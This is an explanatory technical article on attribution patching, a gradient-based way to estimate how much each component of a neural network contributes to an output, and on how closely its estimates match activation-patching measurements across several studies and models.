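# Gradient-based causal attribution in neural networks and why its estimates can be unstable

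## What is the causal effect of an internal activation?

Gradient-based causal attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to one of its outputs. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, usually by tracing a behaviour to a small set of its parts. Researchers can measure a single part's contribution directly by replacing the value it computes, running the rest of the network again and seeing how much the output changes. A large language model has too many parts for this to be practical, so gradient methods use calculus to predict the results of all the replacements at once. Some of these predictions are close to the measured values, but others are badly wrong or change sharply when the prompt changes slightly.

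We can't judge an estimate without knowing what quantity it estimates. "The importance of a neuron" is too vague, because the measured quantity depends on several choices the experimenter makes.

### The network as a graph

A trained network is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a directed graph in which each node is a component, and an arrow runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first is a direct input to the second. A component's activation is the number or vector it computes on a particular input. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. A whole layer can be one node, or every neuron can be a separate node at every position in the text.

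Most of the evidence on gradient attribution comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. In GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that researchers often use as a test bed, the stream is 768 numbers wide and passes through 12 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block.

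Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 heads working side by side. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at position j gives a score s_j, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

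w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The head averages the value vectors using these weights, applies a linear map and adds the result to the stream at the current position. When researchers say that a head attends to a token, they mean that the token's weight is large.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a curved function, the GELU, which is almost flat for strongly negative inputs and almost a straight line for strongly positive ones. Before each block, and again at the end, a normalisation step subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their spread. A final linear map then produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these logits into next-token probabilities.

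Adding to the residual stream is a linear operation. A straight-line prediction can go wrong at the nonlinear operations, which are the softmax, the GELU, the normalisation and the multiplication of attention weights by values.

### Replacing one activation

The usual example is indirect-object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name higher than the other 99.3% of the time. The paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that a name has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from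 the repeated name. Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Activation patching, the direct way to measure a component's effect, needs a second sentence. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, pairs the first with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the right answer is John. Let this second sentence be the base prompt, the one whose run the experimenter alters, and the first the source prompt, which supplies the replacement. The experiment takes three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the network from input to output:

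1. Run the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the base prompt and record the output.
3. Run the base prompt again, overwrite one activation with its stored source value, and let everything downstream recompute.

Write a for the component's activation in the base run and a + δ for its activation in the source run, so that δ is the patch difference. Write M for the metric, the single output number under study, as a function of that one activation, with the base prompt held fixed. Then

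measured effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

In the example, M is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose M is −3 on the base prompt and +3 on the source prompt. These are round figures, but they are close to real values, since GPT-2 small favours the correct name by 3.56 on average. If patching one head moves M from −3 to −1, the head's measured effect is +2, a third of the gap between the prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, routinely divide the effect by this gap, so that 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch to the source prompt's behaviour.

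Nanda applies the procedure to the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the large effects are at the second clause's subject, the only token that differs between the two prompts. The large effects move to the final token around layers 7 and 8, where the S-Inhibition Heads are. The effect is exactly zero at positions before the changed name. GPT-2's activations at each position depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the two runs are identical there and δ is zero.

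### Why the metric is a difference of two scores

A researcher could instead use the probability of "Mary" as the metric, but probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A component would therefore get different scores for the same effect on the logit.

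The logit difference is a better metric. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, since the normalising term in the softmax is the same for both names and cancels. Apart from the final normalisation, it is a linear function of the residual stream, so the effects of separate contributions to the stream add up. It also largely cancels the effect of components that push the model towards predicting a name without favouring either one, since these raise both logits about equally.

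The logit difference has a weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda also describe. The base run strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the model will raise the difference. In the example above, a patch that erased all preference between the names would move M from −3 to 0, half of the full gap, even if the patched activation carried no information about Mary. Looking at the two logits separately reveals these cases. Kramár and colleagues mostly use the negative log-probability of the correct token instead, partly because the logit difference is linear in the final logits and might make a gradient estimate look more accurate than it is.

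### An effect is relative to a comparison

Activation patching finds the components that carry the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that process the landmark. Using an Italian version of the sentence instead identifies components that represent the language, and may leave factual recall unaffected. In the John and Mary pair, components that detect English text or determine that a name should come next have nearly the same activation in both runs, so their measured effect is close to zero, even though the model could not complete the sentence without them.

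The result also depends on how the second prompt is made. On the same task and model, Zhang and Nanda either swapped a name or added random noise to the name's vector. When they used probability as the metric and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, swapping detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and one of the three Name Movers. Adding noise detected two S-Inhibition Heads and no Name Movers.

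The effect of a patch can also depend on its direction. In a fully linear network, exchanging the base and source prompts only changes the sign of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show why this is not always true in other networks. Suppose components A and B both have the value 1 on a prompt that produces some behaviour and 0 on a prompt that does not. The output C depends on both, and the experimenter patches only A.

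| Circuit | A's value 1 copied into the run where both are 0 | A's value 0 copied into the run where both are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0: no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0: C falls from 1 to 0 |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1: C rises from 0 to 1 | 0 OR 1 = 1: no effect |

Copying A's value into the run without the behaviour, called denoising, tests whether A is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying it into the run with the behaviour, called noising, tests whether A is necessary to maintain it. In an AND gate each input is necessary but not sufficient, while in an OR gate each is sufficient but not necessary. A zero effect in one direction is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part in the behaviour. Both structures occur in transformers, AND gates when one head depends on another and OR gates when heads back each other up. Nanda's procedure uses denoising, while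 Kramár and colleagues mostly use noising, so their results measure different effects even for the same head.

A measured effect also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, the same patch may have a different effect once an earlier head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on one connection in the indirect-object circuit, from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover. They fixed the Name Mover's replacement output and changed the earlier head. The Name Mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This is reassuring for this connection, though Kadu et al. treat the result as exploratory. Patching one component at a time would not have revealed a larger shift had there been one.

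### Total, direct and indirect effects

A simple causal diagram has four nodes: the prompt, head A, a later head B, and the metric. Arrows run from the prompt to both heads, from A to B, and from each head to the metric. Head A therefore influences the metric by two routes. Its direct effect travels through the residual stream straight to the output. Its indirect effect travels through B, whose output changes when its input from A changes. Activation patching lets B recompute, so it measures the total effect of A, which includes both the direct and indirect effects.

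We isolate the direct effect by holding B at its base value while patching A. Wang and colleagues do this with path patching, freezing every head except the one under study and recomputing the MLPs and normalisation steps. They therefore count a route through an MLP as direct.

Researchers also use the terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" in a second way. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) use them for the effects of changing the prompt instead of the component. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", and the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1. This change is the total effect of the edit. The indirect effect is the part that flows through one chosen neuron or head. They measure it by activation patching, leaving the prompt alone and giving that component the value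 it would have had after the edit. The same number is therefore both the indirect effect of changing the prompt and the total effect of the component. Work on gradient estimates, including that of Kramár and colleagues, generally uses the terms for the effects of changing the component.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) shows that the total effect of a change equals the sum of its direct and indirect effects in linear systems, and that in general it equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The simple sum can fail in nonlinear systems, so it should be tested in each case. It fails, for example, when A goes from 0 to 1, B copies A, and the output is A AND B. The total effect is 1, but the direct effect with B held at 0 is 0, and the indirect effect with A held at 0 on its direct route is also 0. In the reverse change, A drops from 1 to 0 while B stays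 at 1, and the output falls by 1. Pearl's identity therefore gives the correct total, 0 − (−1) = 1. Vig and colleagues nevertheless found that the simple sum was approximately right for gender bias in the models they studied, and called this surprising in a nonlinear network.

### The cost of measuring everything

The source and base runs can be reused for every component, but each measured effect needs its own patched run, so patching takes one forward pass per component for each prompt pair. This is manageable for heads in a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each head's whole output takes 144 passes per pair. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Nanda estimates that a gradient method would do this about 30,000 times faster.

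A sweep over neurons takes far longer. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, because each neuron counts once at every position. At a thousand forward passes per second, a speed chosen only for illustration, the sweep would take a month for one prompt pair. Averaging the effect over a hundred pairs would take a hundred times as long.

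In practice, a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only those that matter, so Nanda concedes that the comparison with brute force is somewhat unfair. But this search can miss important neurons, because patching a group may show almost no effect if two neurons in it push the metric in opposite directions. The grouping methods that Kramár and colleagues tested rely on a group's effect being roughly the sum of its members' effects, and they still need many patched runs. Attribution patching, the basic gradient method, estimates the effect of every component from two forward passes and one backward pass.

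## How does one backward pass estimate every effect?

Activation patching measures the metric at both the base activation and the source activation. Attribution patching measures the metric and its slope at the base activation only, then estimates the metric at the source activation by assuming the slope stays constant. If the metric rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, a patch that raises the activation by 4 should raise the metric by about 2.

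The formula comes from the Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function near a point in terms of its derivatives at that point:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + terms in δ² and higher powers

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each entry of a. The dot product multiplies each slope by the change in its entry and adds up the results. Dropping the higher terms and subtracting M(a) leaves

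estimate = ∇M(a) · δ ≈ M(a + δ) − M(a)

Nanda argues that the higher-order terms can be dropped because the two prompts differ in a single detail, so patching one component should change the network only slightly. The formula is exact if the metric is linear in the activation. Otherwise it has an error, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) relates to the metric's curvature along δ.

A network with two activations shows both cases. Its output, y = 3h₁ + h₂², is 7 on the base run. The slope of y is 3 with respect to h₁ and 2h₂ with respect to h₂.

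| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Base activation | 1 | 2 |
| Source activation | 0 | 1 |
| Patch difference δ | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient at the base | 3 | 4 |
| Estimate (gradient × δ) | −3 | −4 |
| Output after patching | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Measured effect | 4 − 7 = −3 | 4 − 7 = −3 |

The estimate for h₁ is exact because its slope is 3 everywhere. The slope for h₂ falls from 4 to 2 as h₂ moves to its source value, so using 4 throughout overstates the effect. The two activations have equal measured effects, but the estimates rank h₂ higher.

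### What the backward pass computes

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, uses the chain rule. If x affects z and z affects M, the slope of M with respect to x is the product of the two slopes. If x affects M by several routes, the total slope is the sum of the slopes along each route.

Suppose head A outputs the number a, a later head B takes a as input and outputs b = 2a, and the metric is M = a + b. Backpropagation starts from the metric and first finds its slope with respect to b, which is 1. The slope with respect to a is 1 along the direct route plus 1 × 2 through B, for a total of 3. The second term reuses the slope already found for b. In a large network, backpropagation likewise computes each activation's slope from the slopes of the activations that use it directly, so one sweep from output to input finds every slope.

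Training needs the slopes with respect to the weights. To compute them, the backward pass also has to compute the slopes with respect to the activations, which training software normally discards afterwards but attribution patching keeps. Since the slope for A includes the route through B, the result estimates A's total effect, the same quantity that activation patching measures.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) writes the metric as a function F(t₁, …, t_N), where tᵢδᵢ is added to the activation of component i and later layers recompute. In the base run, every tᵢ is 0. To measure component i's effect, we set tᵢ to 1 and run the network again, so measuring all N effects takes N runs. To estimate the effect, we use the slope of F with respect to tᵢ at the base run. A single backward pass computes all N slopes because F outputs a single number and the slopes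 are all taken at the same point. Explaining two metrics separately would take two backward passes.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the base prompt and store its activations.
3. Run backpropagation from the metric on the base run and store the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the base activation from the source activation, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and sum.

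Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and the arithmetic in step 4 adds a negligible amount. The total is equivalent to about four forward passes per prompt pair, regardless of the number of components. For GPT-2 XL, these four replace 120,000 passes, which gives the 30,000-fold speed-up.

The metric needs a non-zero slope at the base run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular metric, doesn't meet this requirement. It measures how far the patched model's next-token probabilities are from the unpatched model's. Because it is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, the base run is at a minimum, where every slope is zero. Attribution patching then gives every component an estimate of zero. Syed and colleagues used task-specific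 metrics such as the logit difference instead.

### When estimates add up

The twelve heads in a GPT-2 small layer all add their outputs to the residual stream at the same point. The metric therefore has the same gradient g with respect to each head's output, and

g · δ₁ + g · δ₂ + … + g · δ₁₂ = g · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₂)

The right-hand side is the estimate for the whole attention block, since the block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Similarly, a head's estimate over a whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position, and an MLP block's estimate is the sum over its neurons. A researcher can compute the finest-grained estimates once and sum them to get any coarser one. Measured effects don't generally add up this way, because two heads patched together can interact.

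Additivity also means a block's estimate can be near zero because one head contributes +2 and another −2. Patching a whole group can hide the same cancellation, but the gradient method gives each member's estimate without extra passes. Effects can also cancel across prompts, when a component raises the metric on one pair and lowers it on another. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over prompt pairs. Those averages are no longer additive, since heads at +2 and −2 have absolute values that sum to 4 while their block's is 0.

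We also can't add estimates from different layers to get the total change in the metric. In the example with heads A and B, suppose a is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, so that b goes from 0 to 2. The estimates are 3 × 1 = 3 for A and 1 × 2 = 2 for B, which sum to 5. But the metric only rises from 0 to 3 when both heads take their source values. The route from A through B contributes 2, and both estimates include it. Everything in this example is linear, so both estimates equal the measured effects and the mismatch doesn't come from the approximation. Total effects overlap whenever one component feeds another, so we can't treat total effects from different layers as shares of the output.

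### Estimating a single connection

Scoring connections instead of components removes this overlap. The estimate for an edge from an upstream component u to a downstream component v is

edge estimate = (change in u's output) · (gradient of the metric at v's input)

The formula approximates a patch that changes u's output only in the copy of the residual stream that v reads, while every other component still reads u's base value. Nanda pictures this as cloning the stream just before v and taking the derivative with respect to the clone. The gradient at v's input includes only routes through v, and the change in u's output enters that input without passing through any component in between, so the formula isolates the direct connection from u to v. After v, the effect can take any route to the output.

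Syed and colleagues named the method edge attribution patching and used it to find circuits automatically by keeping the k edges with the largest absolute scores. They also showed that it needs no extra backward passes, because a component's input is the sum of everything earlier components have written to the stream. A small change to that input has the same effect on the metric whichever earlier component it comes from, so one gradient at v's input can be used to score every edge into v.

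Estimating every effect from one backward pass matters because edges far outnumber components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The edge estimates need only a dot product for each pair of components, and these can be computed together as a matrix multiplication.

In the example, the edge from A to the output scores 1, the edge from A to B scores 2, and the edge from B to the output scores 2. The two edges leaving A sum to 3, which is A's estimate. The two edges arriving at the output also sum to 3, which is the full change in the metric, with no double counting. By the chain rule, the edges leaving any component sum to the estimate for its output. The edges arriving at a component sum to the estimate for its input, which matches the estimate for its output only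 if the component is linear.

Edge scores show which components matter and how they affect one another. On the indirect-object task, Nanda found that the S-Inhibition Heads act on a Name Mover mainly through its query, which agrees with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching. Nanda treated the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant to make the calculation tractable.

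### Raw gradients and gradient times activation

Several other scores use the same gradient but measure different things. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes two common ones: the size of the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the activation.

The gradient alone measures how much the metric would change per unit of change in the activation, not how far the activation differs between the two prompts. A component that detects English text may have a large gradient, but its activation barely differs between the John and Mary sentences, so δ and the attribution-patching estimate are both close to zero.

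Removing a component by setting its activation to zero means δ = −a, so the estimated effect is −∇M(a) · a, the negative of the gradient times the activation. In the network with y = 3h₁ + h₂², this gives −3 for h₁ and −8 for h₂. Actually setting each one to zero changes the output by −3 and −4. The estimate for h₂ is further off than before because zero is further from the base value than the source value was.

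A zero source is convenient when there is no natural second prompt. Nanda multiplies each attention weight by its gradient on a single prompt, which scores every pair of positions for every head. Without a second prompt, there is no controlled comparison, so on the indirect-object sentence these scores may also pick up heads that predict that a name should come next.

### From pruning to language models

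The zero-source version came first, from work on making image networks smaller. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to delete the feature maps that contributed least. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter computes across an image. The ideal test was to remove each map in turn and record the change in the training loss. This would have taken too much computation, because VGG-16, one of their networks, has 4,224 feature maps, and they planned to retrain the network and rescore the maps after each deletion. They instead estimated each change as the absolute value of the gradient times the activation, both of which were already computed during retraining.

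Optimal Brain Damage, an older pruning method, discarded this first-order term and relied on second derivatives instead. Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, so the term seemed to carry little information. Molchanov and colleagues observed that the term still varies between examples even when its average is zero. Taking absolute values before averaging preserves that variation. They also note that Figurnov and colleagues independently arrived at a similar score in 2016.

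*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the pruning score to find circuits in image networks. Nanda's write-up, which grew out of a project at Anthropic, replaced the zero with an activation from a matched prompt and the training loss with a metric for one behaviour, so the score now estimated the effect of activation patching.

### What researchers attribute today

The formula works for any quantity that the metric depends on smoothly. In language models, researchers usually apply it to heads and neurons, and to the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside each head.

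Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a neuron's high score hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) score learned features instead. They train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and they treat its weight as an activation with its own gradient and δ. The sum leaves out 1–15% of the activation's variance, so they score the remainder as a component too. Their dictionaries have 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, so patching each feature separately takes a great deal of compute. For most of their experiments, they used an estimate that averages several gradients, which takes more compute than using one.

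The same method can estimate the effect of replacing weights instead of activations. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a base model and a version trained to follow instructions on the same prompt. To measure the effect of one head or neuron, Sun and colleagues copy its weights from the trained version into the base model. To estimate that effect, they multiply each weight's difference between the models by its gradient and sum the results. Exact replacement was practical for heads, but they needed the estimate to screen individual neurons.

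In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They score the influence of one piece on another as gradient times activation, multiplied by a learned measure of whether the source piece is needed on that input. During the backward pass, they block the gradient at every piece except the source and the target, so the score covers only the direct connection. On "The princess lost her crown", the strongest contributions to "her" came through pieces that carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word.

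## How close do the estimates come to measured effects?

How close the estimates come to measured effects depends on the component, the model and what we mean by "close". Much of the practical advice still rests on the first comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, which used models that are small by today's standards. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support some of that advice, but in one of the models measured, the estimates and the measured effects are almost unrelated.

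### Small and large components

Nanda made the first comparison on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, plotting estimates against measured effects. The estimates were good for head outputs, for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside heads, and for the outputs of nearly all attention and MLP blocks. They were bad for the residual stream and the first MLP block. The head estimates alone were enough to recover the broad outline of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching.

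A linear estimate works best for small changes, and patching one head usually changes only a small part of the residual stream. Patching the stream itself replaces everything that the next layer reads. Nanda suspected that the normalisation steps in particular make the estimates less accurate. They rescale the stream, so the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream, and early outputs make up a large share of the stream. Nanda had a separate explanation for the first MLP block. In GPT-2 small, later layers seem to read its output as an extended version of the token's own vector. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so little in training would push the model to behave smoothly between one token's vector and another's.

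*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether normalisation was the main cause of the large errors. It compared the original GPT-2 small with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation and a control that kept normalisation during fine-tuning. For patches to the residual stream, the estimates were about equally accurate in all three models, so other nonlinear operations are the more likely cause.

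We also need estimates least for large components, since short prompts have few of them. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary patching for whole layers and gradient estimates for heads and neurons, which tend to behave more linearly.

### Weak correlation, good circuits

Syed and colleagues found much weaker agreement in 2023, when they scored edges instead of components. They tested a four-layer transformer with no MLP blocks on predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. A straight line fitted to the estimates explained 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. The line had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

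I'd be wrong to read that slope as a uniform doubling, and the arithmetic shows why.

The slope of the least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the measured effects' standard deviation to that of the estimates. The correlation was 0.52 and the slope was 0.531, so this ratio was about 1.02. The estimates therefore varied about as much as the measured effects, and the slope was low mostly because the points were scattered around the line.

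Some edges had greatly exaggerated estimates. For these outliers, Syed and colleagues recorded the metric as they gradually moved the edge's activation from its base value to its source value. The curve rose steeply at first and then flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the change.

The same kind of score was nevertheless good for finding circuits. Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching, which uses such scores, with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a slower method that works through the graph, patching edges and removing those that barely affect the metric. The reference circuits came from earlier manual studies of three tasks: predicting indirect objects, completing Python documentation, and completing a range of years with a later year. As the number of edges kept grows, a curve plots the share of the reference circuit's edges that are kept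 against the share of other edges that are kept. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the three tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric.

An approximation to patching can beat a search based on patching in the circuit test because the test only checks whether edges in the manually found circuit score higher than the rest, not whether the scores match measured effects. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25, so few of them ranked near the top. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits are imperfect, and a method could score lower for finding a real edge that earlier researchers had missed. On the Python task, running ACDC on the edges kept by the gradient screen gave better results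 than the screen alone.

### The cost of finding the largest effects

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues built a benchmark based on how researchers would use the estimates. A researcher ranks the components by the absolute size of their estimates, then patches them in that order to measure their real effects. This second step, which they call verification, reveals any overestimated component. A component with a large effect and a small estimate is a more serious problem, because the researcher may stop before reaching it. Nanda likewise considers false negatives much worse than false positives in an exploratory method.

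The benchmark counts the forward passes needed to verify the K components with the largest measured effects, including the cost of making the estimates. The standard of comparison is an oracle that already knows the true order and therefore needs exactly K passes. Suppose the components with the three largest effects are in positions 1, 5 and 2 on the estimated list. Ignoring the cost of the estimates, the calculation is:

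| K | Passes needed | Oracle | Ratio | Weight (1/K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1/3 |

The overall score is a weighted geometric mean of the ratios. Here it is about 1.41, so the search takes about 41% more computation than the oracle's. The weights give the top 10 components about as much influence as the next 90, so the many lower-ranked components don't dominate the score.

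Kramár and colleagues ran the benchmark on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared attribution patching with several ways of using exact patches:

- **Brute force** patches the components one at a time in an arbitrary order.
- **Subsampling** patches random sets of components, then compares the average effect of the sets that include a given component with that of the sets that don't.
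- **Grouping** patches fixed blocks of components and searches the blocks with the largest effects first.

Plain attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any of these methods. The tests covered the parts of attention heads on indirect-object prompts, and neurons on prompts where the next word is a city's country or a choice between "a" and "an". The advantage also held when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, although the estimates were somewhat less effective there. This test matters because pairs of prompts that differ in one detail might have been unusually easy.

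On the city prompt in the 12-billion-parameter model, plain attribution patching ranked many important components far too low. Queries and keys were especially common among these, and Kramár and colleagues proposed a separate fix for them. They state that they tested only the order of the components. Their results don't show how close the estimated magnitudes are to the measured ones, or how many unimportant components receive high estimates.

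### Measurements from 2026

Three papers from 2026 partly address this question. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares the rankings of attention heads in several language models. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* covers every MLP neuron in selected layers of larger models, using tasks involving indirect objects, factual completion and subject–verb agreement.

In the third paper, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the attention output of individual layers in the part of the model that generates the movement. Their metric was the model's error in predicting a recorded demonstration.

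| Source | Model | Components | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Attribution Patching Lies* | Pythia-410M (lowest) to Gemma-2-2B (highest) | Attention heads | Kendall's τ | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* | Gemma-2-9B | MLP neurons | Total error ÷ total effect | 1.4% to 1.8% |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | GR00T N1.7 | Layers' attention outputs | Pearson; Spearman | 0.946; 0.972 |
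| Wulff and Cangelosi | π0.5 | Layers' attention outputs | Pearson; Spearman | 0.089; 0.097 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the estimates put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. A value of 0.35 means about two-thirds of pairs are in the right order, and 0.72 means about 86%. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks.

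The neuron results are the most encouraging, and they extend beyond Gemma. The nine combinations of model and task tested included Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The plain estimates had an error of 2% or less in seven of the nine, and measuring just 16 neurons per layer was enough to reach that level in the other two.

The robot results show that we can't assume the estimates will be accurate on a new model. For ranking layers, the estimates were nearly as good as exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but close to useless in π0.5. Some of the error in π0.5 came from instructions where the estimates predicted a positive effect but patching found a negative one. Leaving out those instructions raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251 and barely changed the Pearson correlation. The two models differ in how language reaches the movement generator and in many other ways, so we can't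 tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

### Why the results do not conflict

An R² of 0.27, an error below 2% and a successful search for the top components can all be accurate reports about the same method. Besides using different models and components, the studies measure different things. Three invented sets of effects show how far the measures can diverge:

| Measured effects | Estimates | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ | Total error ÷ total effect |
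|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100, 3, 2, 1 | 100, 1, 2, 3 | 0.999 | 0 | 4% |
| 10.2, 10.1, 10 | 10, 10.1, 10.2 | −1 | −1 | 1% |

In the first row, every estimate is half the measured effect, but the ranking is correct. In the second, one very large effect makes the correlation very high even though the estimates rank the other effects in reverse order. In the third, the effects are so similar that tiny errors reverse the ranking.

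Estimates can rank heads relatively well and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the best ranking of heads was for Gemma-2-2B on a factual task, but the average error on the five largest effects was 52% of the full range of effects. On factual completion in Gemma-2-9B, the corresponding error for heads was 61%, against 1.8% for neurons in the other paper. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second averages over thousands of neurons and divides by their total effect, and the papers used different prompts and metrics. Reducing the average error also doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports one setting, on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, where a learned method for choosing which heads to verify cut the average error by 11%, but the share of the ten largest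 effects it identified fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

When a researcher uses the estimates to choose which components to verify, errors in magnitude matter only if they push an important component off the shortlist. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the 20 heads with the largest estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest measured effects. The exception, a head that detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest measured effect, but its estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked 27th, so a researcher would have had to verify at least 27 heads to find it. A researcher who wants to report how much each head contributes needs accurate magnitudes as well as a good ranking.

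### When nobody verifies the estimates

Parameter decomposition is a harder test because it uses importance scores during training without verifying them. It aims to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to score the components, keeps the k highest-scoring ones, and trains them to reproduce the original network's output on their own. Measuring importance exactly would have taken a forward pass for every possible combination of removed components.

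A mistaken score does more damage in APD than in a shortlist. APD trains the components it selects for an input to explain that input, which should raise their scores on it further, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. APD worked on three kinds of toy network but needed extensive tuning. Braun and colleagues suggested that the gradient scores might be one reason, since they are first-order approximations and become unreliable when gradients are very small.

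Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient scores. Bushnaq and colleagues gave three reasons for changing the method. APD used too much memory, because each component was as large as the whole network. It was too sensitive to its settings, especially k, which a researcher usually can't know in advance. They also wrote that gradient attributions are "often poor approximations of ground-truth causal importance", citing Syed and colleagues, and that attribution methods sometimes fail basic sanity checks.

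The new method, SPD, defines the importance of a piece of the weights by the effect of removing it. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and trains the altered network to match the original's output. The lower g is, the more the piece can be weakened, and at g = 0 it can be removed entirely. A penalty pushes g towards zero, so a piece should keep a high value only if removing it would change the output. SPD still uses gradients for training, but no longer as the measure of importance.

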